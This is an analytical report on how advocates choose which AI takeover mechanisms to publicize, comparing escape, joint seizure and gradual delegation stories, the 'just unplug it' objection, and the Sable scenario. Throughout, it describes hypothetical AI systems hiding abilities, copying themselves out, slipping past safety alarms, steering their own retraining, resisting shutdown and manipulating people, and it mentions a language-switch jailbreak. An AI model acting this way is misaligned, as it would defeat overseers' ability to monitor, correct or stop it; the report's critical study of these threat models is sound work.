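# How advocacy goals shape which AI takeover mechanisms get publicized

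## What is a takeover mechanism, and why must anyone choose between them?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold decisive power over the world, instead of people and against their wishes. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about something like it in the early days of computing, and the concern has returned as AI systems have grown more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by 96 specialists, some experts think that people losing control of AI is implausible, some think it is likely, and others give it a modest chance but take it seriously because the harm could be so great.

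In 2023 several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement leaves out how AI would cause extinction. Anyone who repeats the warning to a sceptical audience soon has to describe a takeover mechanism, the means by which control passes to AI, such as covert copying, a pandemic, or gradual delegation.

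A takeover mechanism is easy to confuse with a threat model or a scenario. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and under what conditions. A scenario is a step-by-step story of one way the future could go. For example, a security engineer might write that a system with access to its own files and a cloud account could copy itself out before its developers notice. This is a threat model, and its mechanism is covert copying. A scenario would add details such as the company, the month, the tired night shift and what happened the next morning.

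Most takeover stories start with a misaligned system, one that tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. In a mundane example of misalignment from the 2025 review, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. A takeover would require a far more capable system, but no malice. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee will do better at it if nobody can switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the harm requires neither consciousness nor hostility, contrary to the popular picture of a machine that wakes up and turns on its makers. They do not claim that every capable AI must seek power.

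### The families of mechanism

In the conventional story, a single AI system becomes far more capable than the people running it, often through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and their abilities grow rapidly. The system hides its abilities, copies itself onto computers outside its developers' control, and gathers money and machines. It then strikes once, by releasing an engineered disease or attacking infrastructure, before anyone can organise a response. The story requires the system to pull so far ahead, so quickly, that neither governments nor rival systems can catch up.

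In other stories, many systems seize control together because no single one is strong enough. Companies, ministries and armies use AI throughout their work, and the systems follow instructions as long as disobeying would get them shut down. Then a war, a blackout or a serious cyberattack weakens people's ability to respond. A few systems stop complying, more follow, and people discover that they need those same systems to recover. In some versions the systems coordinate in advance, while in others each one reacts as others stop complying, without any plan.

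In the delegation stories, people hand over decisions without any attack because AI makes those decisions faster or more cheaply. Competitors do the same, and eventually nobody can run the firm or the ministry without the systems. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for this in 2025. They argue, according to the summary in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences through their own incentives. Sienicki and Sienicki add the condition that people must also lose every realistic way of getting their authority back. An institution that has delegated a great deal but can still overrule or replace the system does not meet that condition.

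A classification by Bales, which Chin and colleagues also describe, suggests that a slow handover can count as a takeover even if people agreed to every stage. Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people, from incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to acquire desirable things, and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement needs no violence, and it goes against human wishes if people want to take back the decisions they handed over but cannot.

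The families can overlap, since a society that has delegated heavily is an easier target for a seizure. But evidence for one family doesn't necessarily support another. A laboratory test in which a model copies its files to a new server is relevant to the escape story but not to the delegation story. Even then, it supports only one step of the escape story, and Sienicki and Sienicki say each further step needs its own argument.

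### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 review also contains a simpler division, based on whether AI systems act against oversight. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight, for example by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems until meaningful oversight is no longer possible.

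The passive kind can happen in two ways. The systems' decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for people to check properly, or for anyone to have an incentive to try. People may also stop checking decisions they could check, because they trust the systems and no rule requires them to continue. Competition makes both more likely, since a firm that checks everything may lose to one that doesn't.

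Active loss of control also has two versions. In the first, someone designs or instructs a system to resist control, perhaps out of malice or because they believe humanity ought to give way. One founding figure in machine learning has argued that "we should not resist succession". In the second, nobody intends the system to resist control, but it does so because it is misaligned. Researchers have focused mostly on this version.

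The escape and joint-seizure stories are active, and the delegation stories are passive. This distinction reappears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The vocabulary has not settled, and some writers draw a related contrast between "decisive" and "accumulative" scenarios.

Active and passive loss of control call for different evidence. For active loss of control, the 2026 edition lists three factors: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Researchers can test the first two on a model in a laboratory. Evidence for passive loss of control has to come from studying people. The same edition summarises a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people working with AI suggestions were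 less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. This is a sound reason to doubt human checkers, but the experiment used an annotation task, which is very different from a government that cannot function without its software.

Neither kind always amounts to a takeover. Computer viruses have long spread beyond anyone's power to recall them, and the internet has not collapsed.

### The arithmetic of added detail

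A ten-minute speech has room for one or two stories, and a briefing for a minister has room for less. Books also have limited space. In *One Extinction Scenario*, an online note to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain that a longer version would have explored several scenarios. Even the 2026 safety report, which has an entire section on loss of control, covers only the active kind there and leaves the passive kind to a footnote.

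A writer could avoid choosing by publishing a set of branching futures, as climate scientists do. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts such sets with "What 2026 looks like", a 2021 blog post in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo follows a single path. A set shows the range of possibilities, but within a fixed length each branch gets fewer pages, leaving less room than a single path would for the details that make a scenario believable. Yudkowsky and Soares cite persuasiveness as a reason for writing a scenario at all: "Stories can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot".

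The particulars have a cost in probability. Take a story with ten steps, give each step an 80% chance of going as told, and suppose that the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the chances of another. The chance that the whole story happens is

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 (ten times) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. A reader who rightly nods at every step will be wrong about the whole nearly nine times in ten. For the story to reach even odds, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

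Real steps are seldom independent. If a system has already escaped unnoticed, it is easier to believe that it could also rent computers unnoticed. If each step has a 95% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the ten-step story has about a 60% chance. The 11% therefore illustrates the effect and does not estimate the probability of any actual scenario. In every case, adding a detail can never make a story more probable, and it makes the story less probable unless the detail was certain.

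Takeover can be much more likely than any single story of how it happens. If five independent stories each have an 11% chance of coming true and all end in takeover, the chance that at least one happens is about 44%. Yudkowsky and Soares use this reasoning to defend telling a story they do not expect to come true. They argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. The arithmetic is right, but the paths may not be independent. If all five stories require developers to miss the same warning signs, catching those signs would prevent all five. A reader who has seen only one story cannot judge whether the paths are independent.

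### What a scenario is for

No single story can represent every possible takeover, so it matters whether its author offers it as a forecast, an illustration or a recommendation. A forecast claims that something will happen, and can be judged by comparing it with what does. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a forecast, since its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". An illustration shows that something could happen and what it might look like. The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an illustration, and the book states that it is not a prediction. The fair test is whether its steps are possible and whether it resembles the other paths it represents. A recommendation describes what people ought to do. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.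 The group describes the plan as what it thinks should happen and "plausible enough to aim for". Showing that governments couldn't do this would refute the recommendation, but pointing out that they probably won't does not.

One document can mix these purposes. AI 2027 has two endings. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, calls the happier ending "an exercise in hope" and the other the only realistic path.

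Advocates can also have good reasons to emphasize a scenario they don't think is the most likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. The planners may never agree on how likely the war is, but they prepare because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to respond to without a plan. By that reasoning, a low-probability scenario can be the right one to publicize, provided the audience knows why it was chosen.

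### Who does the choosing

The people who make these choices work under different pressures. Campaign groups want the public or a government to act. Forecasters want to protect their track records. Laboratories publish experiments and safety policies, and tend to describe dangers that they can measure in their own models. Chin and colleagues report, for example, that xAI's policy treats loss of control as one of two main categories of risk and tracks it through tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. Official reports have to be acceptable to many experts, and the 2025 safety report recommends no specific policies. Video and podcast makers need to hold an audience's attention. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), for example, present an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo about the AI 2040 plan.

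People can move from one role to another. The news site Semafor described the AI Futures Project as making a gloomy prediction one year and advocating a US–Chinese pause the next.

Choosing a mechanism for effect is different from lying. Suppose a speaker thinks gradual delegation is the most likely route to takeover and a sudden strike is less likely but possible. She tells a room of generals about the strike, because generals know how to respond to an attack. She believes everything she says, but her audience may still leave thinking that she mainly expects a strike. She could have prevented this with one sentence. Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, included such a sentence in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, where he suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case rather than the team's median. If the speaker had described the strike while believing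 it impossible, she would have been dishonest, which is a much more serious fault.

In this report, persuasive selection means choosing which mechanism to publicize for its effect on an audience rather than its likelihood or importance, as the speaker did. It is hard to prove from the outside. A match between a group's story and its policy is weak evidence, because people who fear a threat will naturally ask for the policy that addresses it. Better evidence is an author's own account of why they told one story and left out another, or a gap between the mechanism they publicize and the one they privately rate as most likely.

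## How does the objection "just unplug it" shape the story that is told?

Sceptics often dismiss AI takeover by saying that someone could switch the machine off, that it has no body, or that nobody can explain how it would take over. An advocate who wants to keep the conversation going has to tell a story in which the objection fails. This narrows the choice of mechanism before the advocate has asked which one is most likely.

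### "Just unplug it"

Briggs states the objection plainly in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, writing that AI is "just computer models, hooked to the wall by cords that can be unplugged". He reports that some people replied that AI was putting hidden copies of itself everywhere, and others that so much now runs on it that everything would crash if anyone pulled the plug. The first reply leads to a story in which people can't reach every switch, and the second to one in which they can reach the switch but are afraid to use it.

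A story about hidden copies needs a period when nobody notices anything wrong. The system must seem harmless until it is running on computers its developers don't control, or it must move so quickly that people notice too late. This rules out a system that disobeys openly while it is still in one company's data centre, because the listener will assume the company would unplug it. A clumsy attempt that people catch and stop may be reasonable to expect from an early system, but it doesn't work as a reply to Briggs.

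Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office put the same question to a visiting specialist, who wrote up the answer in *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI safety researchers usually answer by describing a system's motive for avoiding shutdown, as with the coffee-fetching machine. The specialist thought of that answer too, but was pleased that the conversation focused on the mechanics of shutdown, and called motives "a separate question". The specialist advises readers who face the same choice to consider their audience. The post openly describes fitting an explanation to its listeners, but it is a mild example because the officials had asked about the mechanics.

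The post calls the quality of being hard to shut down "un-unpluggability" and lists six properties that produce it. Any one of them could be sufficient on its own if it were strong enough.

| Property | Why it makes shutdown hard | Who has most reason to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Developers competing for customers |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power, or its harmful aims, in time | The system itself |
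| Robustness | Backups keep it running when one part stops | Developers who want a reliable product |
| Dependence | People would lose something they value | Developers competing for customers |
| Defence | The system can retaliate, deter people or win them over | The system itself |
| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or acquires resources | The system itself |

Defence, expansionism and hidden aims mostly describe a hostile AI. The post's author expects them to arrive later than the others, once there are general systems that understand their own situation, although human mistakes or malice could produce them sooner. Dependence describes how people behave. Those who would suffer from the collapse of a bank that is "too big to fail" have a reason to prop it up, and the same would be true of an AI system on which livelihoods depended. Robustness is ordinary engineering, since companies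 already design software to survive the loss of a machine. Rapidity fits stories with or without a hostile AI.

Half the list therefore needs no hostile AI, and the author expects the first real difficulties to come from dependence, including emotional dependence on systems that people treat as "pets, friends, or partners". In a later comment elsewhere, the author called this a neglected concern. It doesn't fit the usual story well, in which everyone wants to unplug the AI but can't. Here some people don't want to, so the hard question is who "we" are when someone proposes that we unplug it.

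The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, has published a story built entirely on dependence. In *Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay that represents its author's views rather than the whole institute's, people give AI control willingly. Hospitals, banks and power grids adopt it because it makes them work better, and firms that stop to check its advice lose out to competitors. Each new system is harder to give up than the last. If a hospital that used to save 100 lives a week saves 200 with AI, anyone who proposes removing it is proposing 100 deaths a week.

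By then, a shutdown is physically possible, but nobody can get the agreement it needs. The essay's main historical example is the US government's 1931 proposal to cut the country's electricity for two minutes in memory of Thomas Edison. Critics objected to the expense and the danger, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay also cites the harm done by real power failures, including about 700 deaths in Texas in 2021. It concludes that "we can just shut it down" is a "fabricated option", a choice that exists in theory but that nobody will be in a position to take.

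This plot needs no escape, secret copies or weapon. It still depends on a hostile AI, because the essay assumes that powerful systems will develop goals incompatible with human survival and explains only how they would gain the means to act on them. Its evidence about people is also uneven. A tribute to an inventor is weak evidence of how people would act in an emergency. MIRI's essay concedes this and reasonably answers that an emergency motivates only those who believe in it. Briggs draws the opposite lesson from outages, pointing out that airlines, air traffic control and the SWIFT payment network have all gone down, "yet we abide". His examples show that societies can survive short, accidental failures, but neither writer has a close precedent for governments choosing a long one on the advice of experts they distrust.

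Escape and dependence can also go together. One reader of the "un-unpluggability" post thought the most likely path began with people relying on many narrow systems. A more general AI would later emerge among those systems, inherit the infrastructure and wait for a war or a pandemic before using it. The reader had previously imagined the AI coming first and luring people into dependence, but now considered that much less likely.

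### "It has no body"

A US congressman has said that the possible harms of AI "do not include an army of evil robots". Most people picture that army from the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer called Skynet uses humanoid machines to wage war on people. As Butterick argues in *Domination*, this makes little economic sense, because an AI bent on conquest would have simpler and cheaper methods than building robot soldiers. Advocates therefore have reason to drop the robot army, which is both implausible and easy to laugh at. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* notes that some AI risk researchers seem to dislike the Skynet scenario, but defends it as a great example for studying how a hostile system would fare against people.

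Without a robot army, the AI needs another way to act, and human helpers are the easiest choice for a writer. A system that can hold thousands of telephone conversations at once could hire staff, set up companies and bribe officials without most of the people involved learning who they work for. A listener may accept that an AI could make the calls and still be certain that she would hang up. The best reply is that the takeover could succeed without her, as long as a few people are greedy or frightened enough to help and most of the others are merely confused.

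*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a takeover would need no "magical" technology, only ordinary weapons and a very good strategist. Its model is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed that all was well. In the post's story, an AI company relies on an advisory system that it doesn't understand and keeps secret to protect its lead. The system breaks into rival companies and installs copies of itself, then persuades one company to build useful robots. The robots sell well, and within a few years the great powers are using them in their factories and armies. Eventually the AI controls everything people use to check what is going on. The killing comes last, and the post offers several ways it might happen without choosing one.

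The robots return, but as products that people buy. The author considers automating the economy harder than the killing, because an AI that killed its maintenance workers too early would soon lose its electricity. This serious constraint pushes the story towards a long wait. It also brings the plot close to MIRI's, since people install the machinery themselves in both. But the Stuxnet version depends on deception from the beginning, while MIRI's needs none for the handover.

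Answering the objection this way gives the sceptic a new argument. One commenter replied that the post "concedes the entire argument" for regulating uses of AI rather than intelligence itself. If the AI can do harm only through robot factories and weapons, people can keep control of those. The author could answer that a sufficiently deceptive system would get round such controls, but then the takeover depends mainly on deception and the robots hardly matter.

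The objection also turns attention to physical violence. When people ask how a program could hurt somebody, a takeover in which nobody gets hurt starts to seem irrelevant. But a government that can no longer overrule its software has lost control, even if the software can't act physically.

### "How would it actually do it?"

Some advocates decline to say how an AI would avoid being unplugged. *The problem* (2025), MIRI's general introduction to the subject, argues that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do seems impossible today, but that this is no reason for optimism because most goals it might have would be very bad for people. A chess beginner can be sure that a grandmaster will beat him without being able to say which move will do it.

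Many sceptics find this unsatisfying, with some reason, since a chess game has no supply chains or power cuts. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* describes an argument that goes round in circles. Someone suggests that AI could kill everyone with nanobots, someone else explains why that isn't very plausible, and the first side responds that the critic is missing the point. Briggs similarly complains that when someone pins down one reason for panic, people abandon it for another.

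The advocates' side of this deserves some sympathy. After about twelve years of making the case, one advocate reported that listeners tend to ask for a single story, think of a way to prevent it, and feel safe again until they hear the next one. He started showing people a film of a crowd instead, slowed down so much that the people barely move, and asked them to imagine AI systems making decisions while humans stood about like plants. He tried the comparison on around 30 people, about half of whom saw the film, and found all of them more thoughtful afterwards. This is his impression of his own conversations, so it is weak evidence that the method works.

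It may also work for a bad reason. Thinking faster doesn't make everything else faster. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so moving the same machine 100 times faster takes

100² = 10,000 times the energy.

Critics of the slow-motion argument worried that audiences would forget that experiments take time, concrete has to set, and people answer emails on their own schedule. Its defenders replied that these delays give an AI a reason to work around people, which is true, though working around them also takes time.

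A demand for the exact method excludes several mechanisms that may be important. A story can't include a method that nobody has thought of, even though a system much cleverer than its opponents would presumably find some. Gradual delegation is also hard to dramatize, because it has no single act to point to. And writers can most easily fill a gap in the plot by making the AI smarter, which leaves out systems that aren't brilliant. *Slopworld 2035* notes that takeover scenarios tend to assume AI far smarter than the best humans, and instead describes AI "dumber than us" ruining humanity because of hype, greed, overconfidence and contempt for expertise. Because people cause the disaster in that scenario, it is unlikely to satisfy someone who asked how the AI would do it.

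### From nanotechnology to engineered pandemics

For years the best-known specific answer to this objection was nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. In Yudkowsky's version, a system with internet access uses commercial suppliers and an unwitting human helper to get the first tiny machines made, and those build the rest. He explains in *AGI Ruin* that he chose nanotechnology because there has been detailed analysis of what it could at least achieve, and "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point". If the least a powerful system could do is enough to defeat humanity, the argument doesn't require knowing what the system would actually choose.

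This reason concerns the strength of the argument more than the likelihood of the scenario, and the example suits that purpose. It deals with all the objections at once, because the machines need no robot soldiers, the helper doesn't know what he is helping with, and by the time anyone tries to unplug the AI, doing so no longer matters. It also gives the AI a replacement for human workers. *AGI Ruin* claims that an AI could become "independent of human infrastructure", and a weapon alone wouldn't achieve that.

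The technical objections concern what happens after the microscopic machines are built. *One does not simply replace the humans* finds "a bit of a magic leap" in the assumption that the AI keeps control of them, because machines that small have very little computing power of their own. Other sceptics ask what such a machine could do to the human body that bacteria haven't already tried over billions of years. Defenders reply that large animals also evolved for a long time to survive one another, but this didn't prepare them for people with tools. An advocate who gets into this exchange ends up defending nanotechnology to someone who asked about AI.

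In the comments on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, one commenter called both its story and Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario "far too fairy tale like" and recommended an engineered virus instead. The commenter argued that a virus would need no new technology beyond the AI itself, and that if any scenario could convince the sceptics, this one would. Covid had already shown everyone what a new virus could do. Another commenter objected that nobody can reliably predict how an altered organism will behave without testing it, that a disease that kills almost everyone it infects runs out of people to spread it, and that frightened governments close their borders. On this view, a pandemic could be a catastrophe without being decisive enough for the takeover story.

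The pandemic story's advantage is partly its familiarity, but it brings back a problem that the nanotechnology story had solved. A pandemic gives the AI a weapon but no workforce to keep the power stations running, so a writer has to add robots or leave enough people alive to do the work.

Pandemics have become a common example, and one features in the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The forum argument explains why an advocate might prefer this example, but it isn't evidence that Yudkowsky or anyone else switched to it for that reason. A real pandemic that killed millions, and rapid progress in biology, could also have changed people's honest opinion of which threat was greater.

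Other advocates think even a pandemic is too exotic. They have discussed a "mom test", which a scenario passes if the writer's mother, who takes no interest in AI, would believe it. Strictly applied, the test excludes bioweapons, boiling oceans and AI that can talk anyone into anything. A story about engineered diseases adds a second thing she doesn't understand and has to take on trust. So does one about Stuxnet, which she has probably never heard of. In the kind of story that passes, which is closer to MIRI's, greedy and frightened people put AI in charge of industry, and increasingly automated firms ruin the climate and the land that humans live on.

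The discussion of this test contains the clearest case of persuasive selection among these examples. The test's proposer thinks a capable AI could persuade his mother, but leaves this out because neither she nor most people would believe it. Another participant objected that advocates shouldn't drop engineered disease, because it is a real weakness, and reported that British civil servants had taken it seriously in 2023. Both may be right about their audiences, but neither the mother's disbelief nor the civil servants' willingness to listen is evidence of how likely either threat is.

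### Does a good answer make takeover likely?

One plausible mechanism is enough to refute the claim that none exists. A scientist at RAND, the American research institute, wrote in Scientific American about a project to test a claim of this kind, the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described" in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Disproving it, the scientist wrote, would mean that AI might pose a real extinction risk. The team's 2025 report, as quoted in The Sociable, examined three scenarios and found that deliberately overheating the planet was "a true extinction threat", but that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it. So even a physically possible catastrophe needed a further argument to connect it with AI.

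The rest of the case for takeover needs its own support. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses four premises, and only the first is that people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. Another is that competition will lead them to build it if they can. A simple sum for the active kind of takeover shows how much depends on such premises:

P(takeover) = P(people build a capable system) × P(it tries, if built) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

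Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener puts the first two probabilities at 50% and 10%, and the third at zero because someone would pull the plug. Her total is zero. If a good story persuades her that an attempt would succeed half the time, her total becomes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5%. If she had thought the system 80% likely to try, instead of 10%, the same story, no more convincing than before, would have raised her total to 20%, eight times as high. At 10%, even a story that convinced her an attempt was certain to succeed would raise her total only to 5%.

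Many sceptics may have doubted the earlier terms all along. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggested that people who say AI couldn't kill us often mean that it won't be that clever, or won't want to. The post was partly a reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said there were too many gaps in the story leading from the training of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to everyone's death. It starts with a superhuman AI that already wants to kill humanity, and another commenter pointed out that this skips the part Aaronson had asked about.

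Another comment under the same post uses the term "exploratory engineering" for something close to an illustration, a sketch of what would be possible, often under assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. Yudkowsky's lower bound is exploratory engineering, so it addresses only the objection that "it couldn't". *Takeover Not Required* makes the bolder claim that people will by default fail to shut the system down. That is a forecast about human behaviour, so it needs evidence about what people do.

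The essay criticizes optimists for confusing what could happen with what they should expect to happen, and it warns that anyone can nearly always invent a plausible story in which things go well. The same is true of stories in which things go badly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which it says relies on parables and a fictional AI instead of a theory that data could refute. Testing the unplugging objection would mean looking at how long operators actually take to notice that a valuable system is misbehaving, who has the authority to stop it, and how often they decide that stopping it would cost too much.

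## Why did the best-known scenarios take the form they did?

The two best-known takeover scenarios appeared in 2025. The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September, and its middle part tells the story of an AI called Sable. Both teams have publicly explained their aims, so readers can compare those aims with the texts.

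### The Sable story

Scott Alexander summarises the plot in his review on Astral Codex Ten. A company called Galvanic builds Sable, which gets cleverer the more chips it runs on, and leaves it working on hard maths problems for sixteen hours. Its thinking drifts into a form that the company's safety checks don't recognise, and it decides to improve itself and escape. Galvanic intends to release only a weaker consumer version, so Sable arranges for the next round of training to pass its aims on to that version. After the release, some of the consumer copies steal the files they need to run elsewhere, and others steal cryptocurrency to rent computers where Sable can work unwatched. It gathers money, laboratories and human helpers, some of whom think it is their boyfriend. Sable could make a disease that kills everyone, but it needs people to keep its data centres running, so it releases a mild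 cold that gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous computing power and let AI do the work of the sick. Eventually it makes itself vastly more intelligent and no longer needs people. It either kills them directly or expands its factories until the waste heat boils the oceans.

The plot combines covert copying, an engineered pandemic and a handover of the economy, three elements that often appear in separate stories. The pandemic serves to bring about the handover, which also solves the workforce problem in most pandemic stories.

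Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration. In *Resources for Part II*, the online notes to that part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they warn against getting "too fixated on one particular narrative". They include alternatives where they can, to show that the ending doesn't depend on any one choice. For example, Sable's workforce may be robots or tiny molecular machines, whichever it can build first. If Galvanic had noticed the danger and stopped, a less careful company might have gone ahead. But neither alternative has AI becoming dangerous slowly, over years, while people watch.

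### What the video changed

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in AI safety and similar fields, retold the Sable scenario in a 40-minute video. Its video team, AI in Context, published *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which lists the main changes and gives a reason for each.

| Sable in the book | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|
| Has a long-term memory and keeps what it learns | Simplicity |
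| Gets cleverer as one mind when it runs on more chips ("parallel scaling") | Simplicity and likeness to current AI |
| Reasons in strings of numbers instead of words ("neuralese") | Simplicity and likeness to current AI |
| Thinks more than a trillion such strings in one night | Likeness to current AI |
| Steers its next round of training through the way it solves maths problems | Simplicity and likeness to current AI |
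| Develops new ways of thinking that the safety checks miss | Simplicity and likeness to current AI |
| Could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention | Simplicity and likeness to current AI |
| Tampers with the smaller consumer model and builds an obedient specialist in biomedicine | Simplicity |

The team gives simplicity as a reason for seven changes and likeness to current AI for six. It simplified mostly to save running time, because the video also had to cover the book's arguments. It made the AI more like current systems to show that "you don't necessarily need major architectural breakthroughs" for a situation to become risky, though it did not think the book's choices were unrealistic. So it chose this version of the mechanism partly for what viewers would learn from it. The choice also makes the argument sounder, because viewers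 have to accept fewer assumptions.

The book's Sable depends heavily on scale. It produces 100 strings of numbers a second on each of 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, or 57,600 seconds:

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1.152 trillion

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that if each string meant as much as one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all. They compare the result to 200,000 brains that share memories. In the video, Sable consists of many separate copies, thinks in words, and adjusts its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Viewers therefore see something like a more capable version of a present-day chatbot, run in large numbers.

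This matters most in explaining why nobody notices. In the book, Galvanic has alarms for dangerous thoughts, but Sable's ideas change until the alarms no longer detect them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alarm triggered by talk of gods throwing lightning. It might work in both Spanish and English but still miss someone who explained the same storm by electricity and air pressure.

If Sable thinks in ordinary words, its makers have a better chance of reading its plans. The AI Futures Project expects events to be "importantly different and more optimistic" than in its own scenario if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English. One participant in an online discussion of the book doubted that English would help so much, since a model could develop sarcasm that a monitor would take literally. Even so, by showing a more familiar kind of AI, the video loses the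 book's main explanation of why the alarms fail.

*If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the 80,000 Hours page that accompanies the video, links to the list of changes, critiques of the book, and sources on seven parts of the story, including self-improvement, biological risk and resistance to shutdown. Its source for a single training run that brings huge progress is the ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's o1 model. Few retellings are this open about their changes, but people who only watch the video will learn its mechanism and may assume that the book's is the same.

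### The sudden jump

Critics of the book had already asked why its story included parallel scaling. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls it a "deus ex machina". He doesn't find it especially implausible, but he says it turns the more moderate story, in which many competing systems improve over years, into MIRI's story, in which one system suddenly becomes dangerous. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should spend more time defending it. If they don't think it's likely, he can't see why they introduced it "besides to rig the game in their favor".

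Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he helped write AI 2027 and presents it as the better way to tell such a story, though he does recommend the book. He offers two kinder explanations than rigging. Yudkowsky and Soares may sincerely expect one AI to go from harmless to frightening too fast for anyone to react. Or they may still be answering people who told them, around 2005, that nobody would be foolish enough to let a dangerous AI near the internet or a factory. If so, the hacking and the pandemic are there to "earn" the scene in which people hand Sable the economy. Alexander thinks companies will hand it over anyway, because it makes economic sense. If his second explanation is right, the "just unplug it" kind of argument shaped the Sable story too, but this is his guess about Yudkowsky and Soares's motives.

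In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier argues that "fast takeoff", a rapid leap from below human ability to far above it, drives the Sable story and supports the book's claim that humanity will get only one attempt at controlling superintelligence. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from a series of weaker systems that misbehave. Yet by her account the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

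The argument continued on LessWrong, where Clara Collier withdrew her most extreme description of the leap but maintained that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. A defender of the book cited passages in which AI models have been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and in which Galvanic's engineers, rather than Sable, designed Sable's wordless way of reasoning. The defender also compared the three technical advances behind Sable with those between real generations of models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, and thought critics could fairly object that the story is at roughly the 80th percentile of strangeness among possible futures, but not that it relies on magic.

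Collier reasonably replied that if Sable differs from earlier models only in degree, then whatever researchers learned from containing those models should help them contain Sable. The defender answered that safeguards have often failed in ways that surprised their makers. In one example from the book, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could get around this by asking for forbidden content in Portuguese. This is evidence that a safeguard can fail when the form of a request changes, but it doesn't show that every safeguard must eventually fail. Collier pointed out that plenty have worked.

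None of this gives much reason to think that Yudkowsky and Soares chose the jump for its effect on readers. Alexander complains that each twist gives readers another chance to decide that the story sounds crazy. Writers who cared only about persuasion would probably have preferred the gradual version, which he finds more believable. Yudkowsky was also describing runaway self-improvement in the 2000s, long before this book, so sincere belief explains the jump better than strategy does. Yudkowsky and Soares do justify their decision to tell a story by its effect on readers. The drawback is that readers encounter a heavily disputed assumption as a plot event, with no need for a supporting argument.

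### Can anyone test a story?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object to the storytelling in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have an interest in the answer too, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by acknowledging that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They note that one of the book's three parts is entirely the Sable story. The chapter on why AI would develop alien aims contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two creatures from space and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink. They find effectively no research in that chapter. Their main complaint is that nobody can check a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence and none about the systems that come before it.

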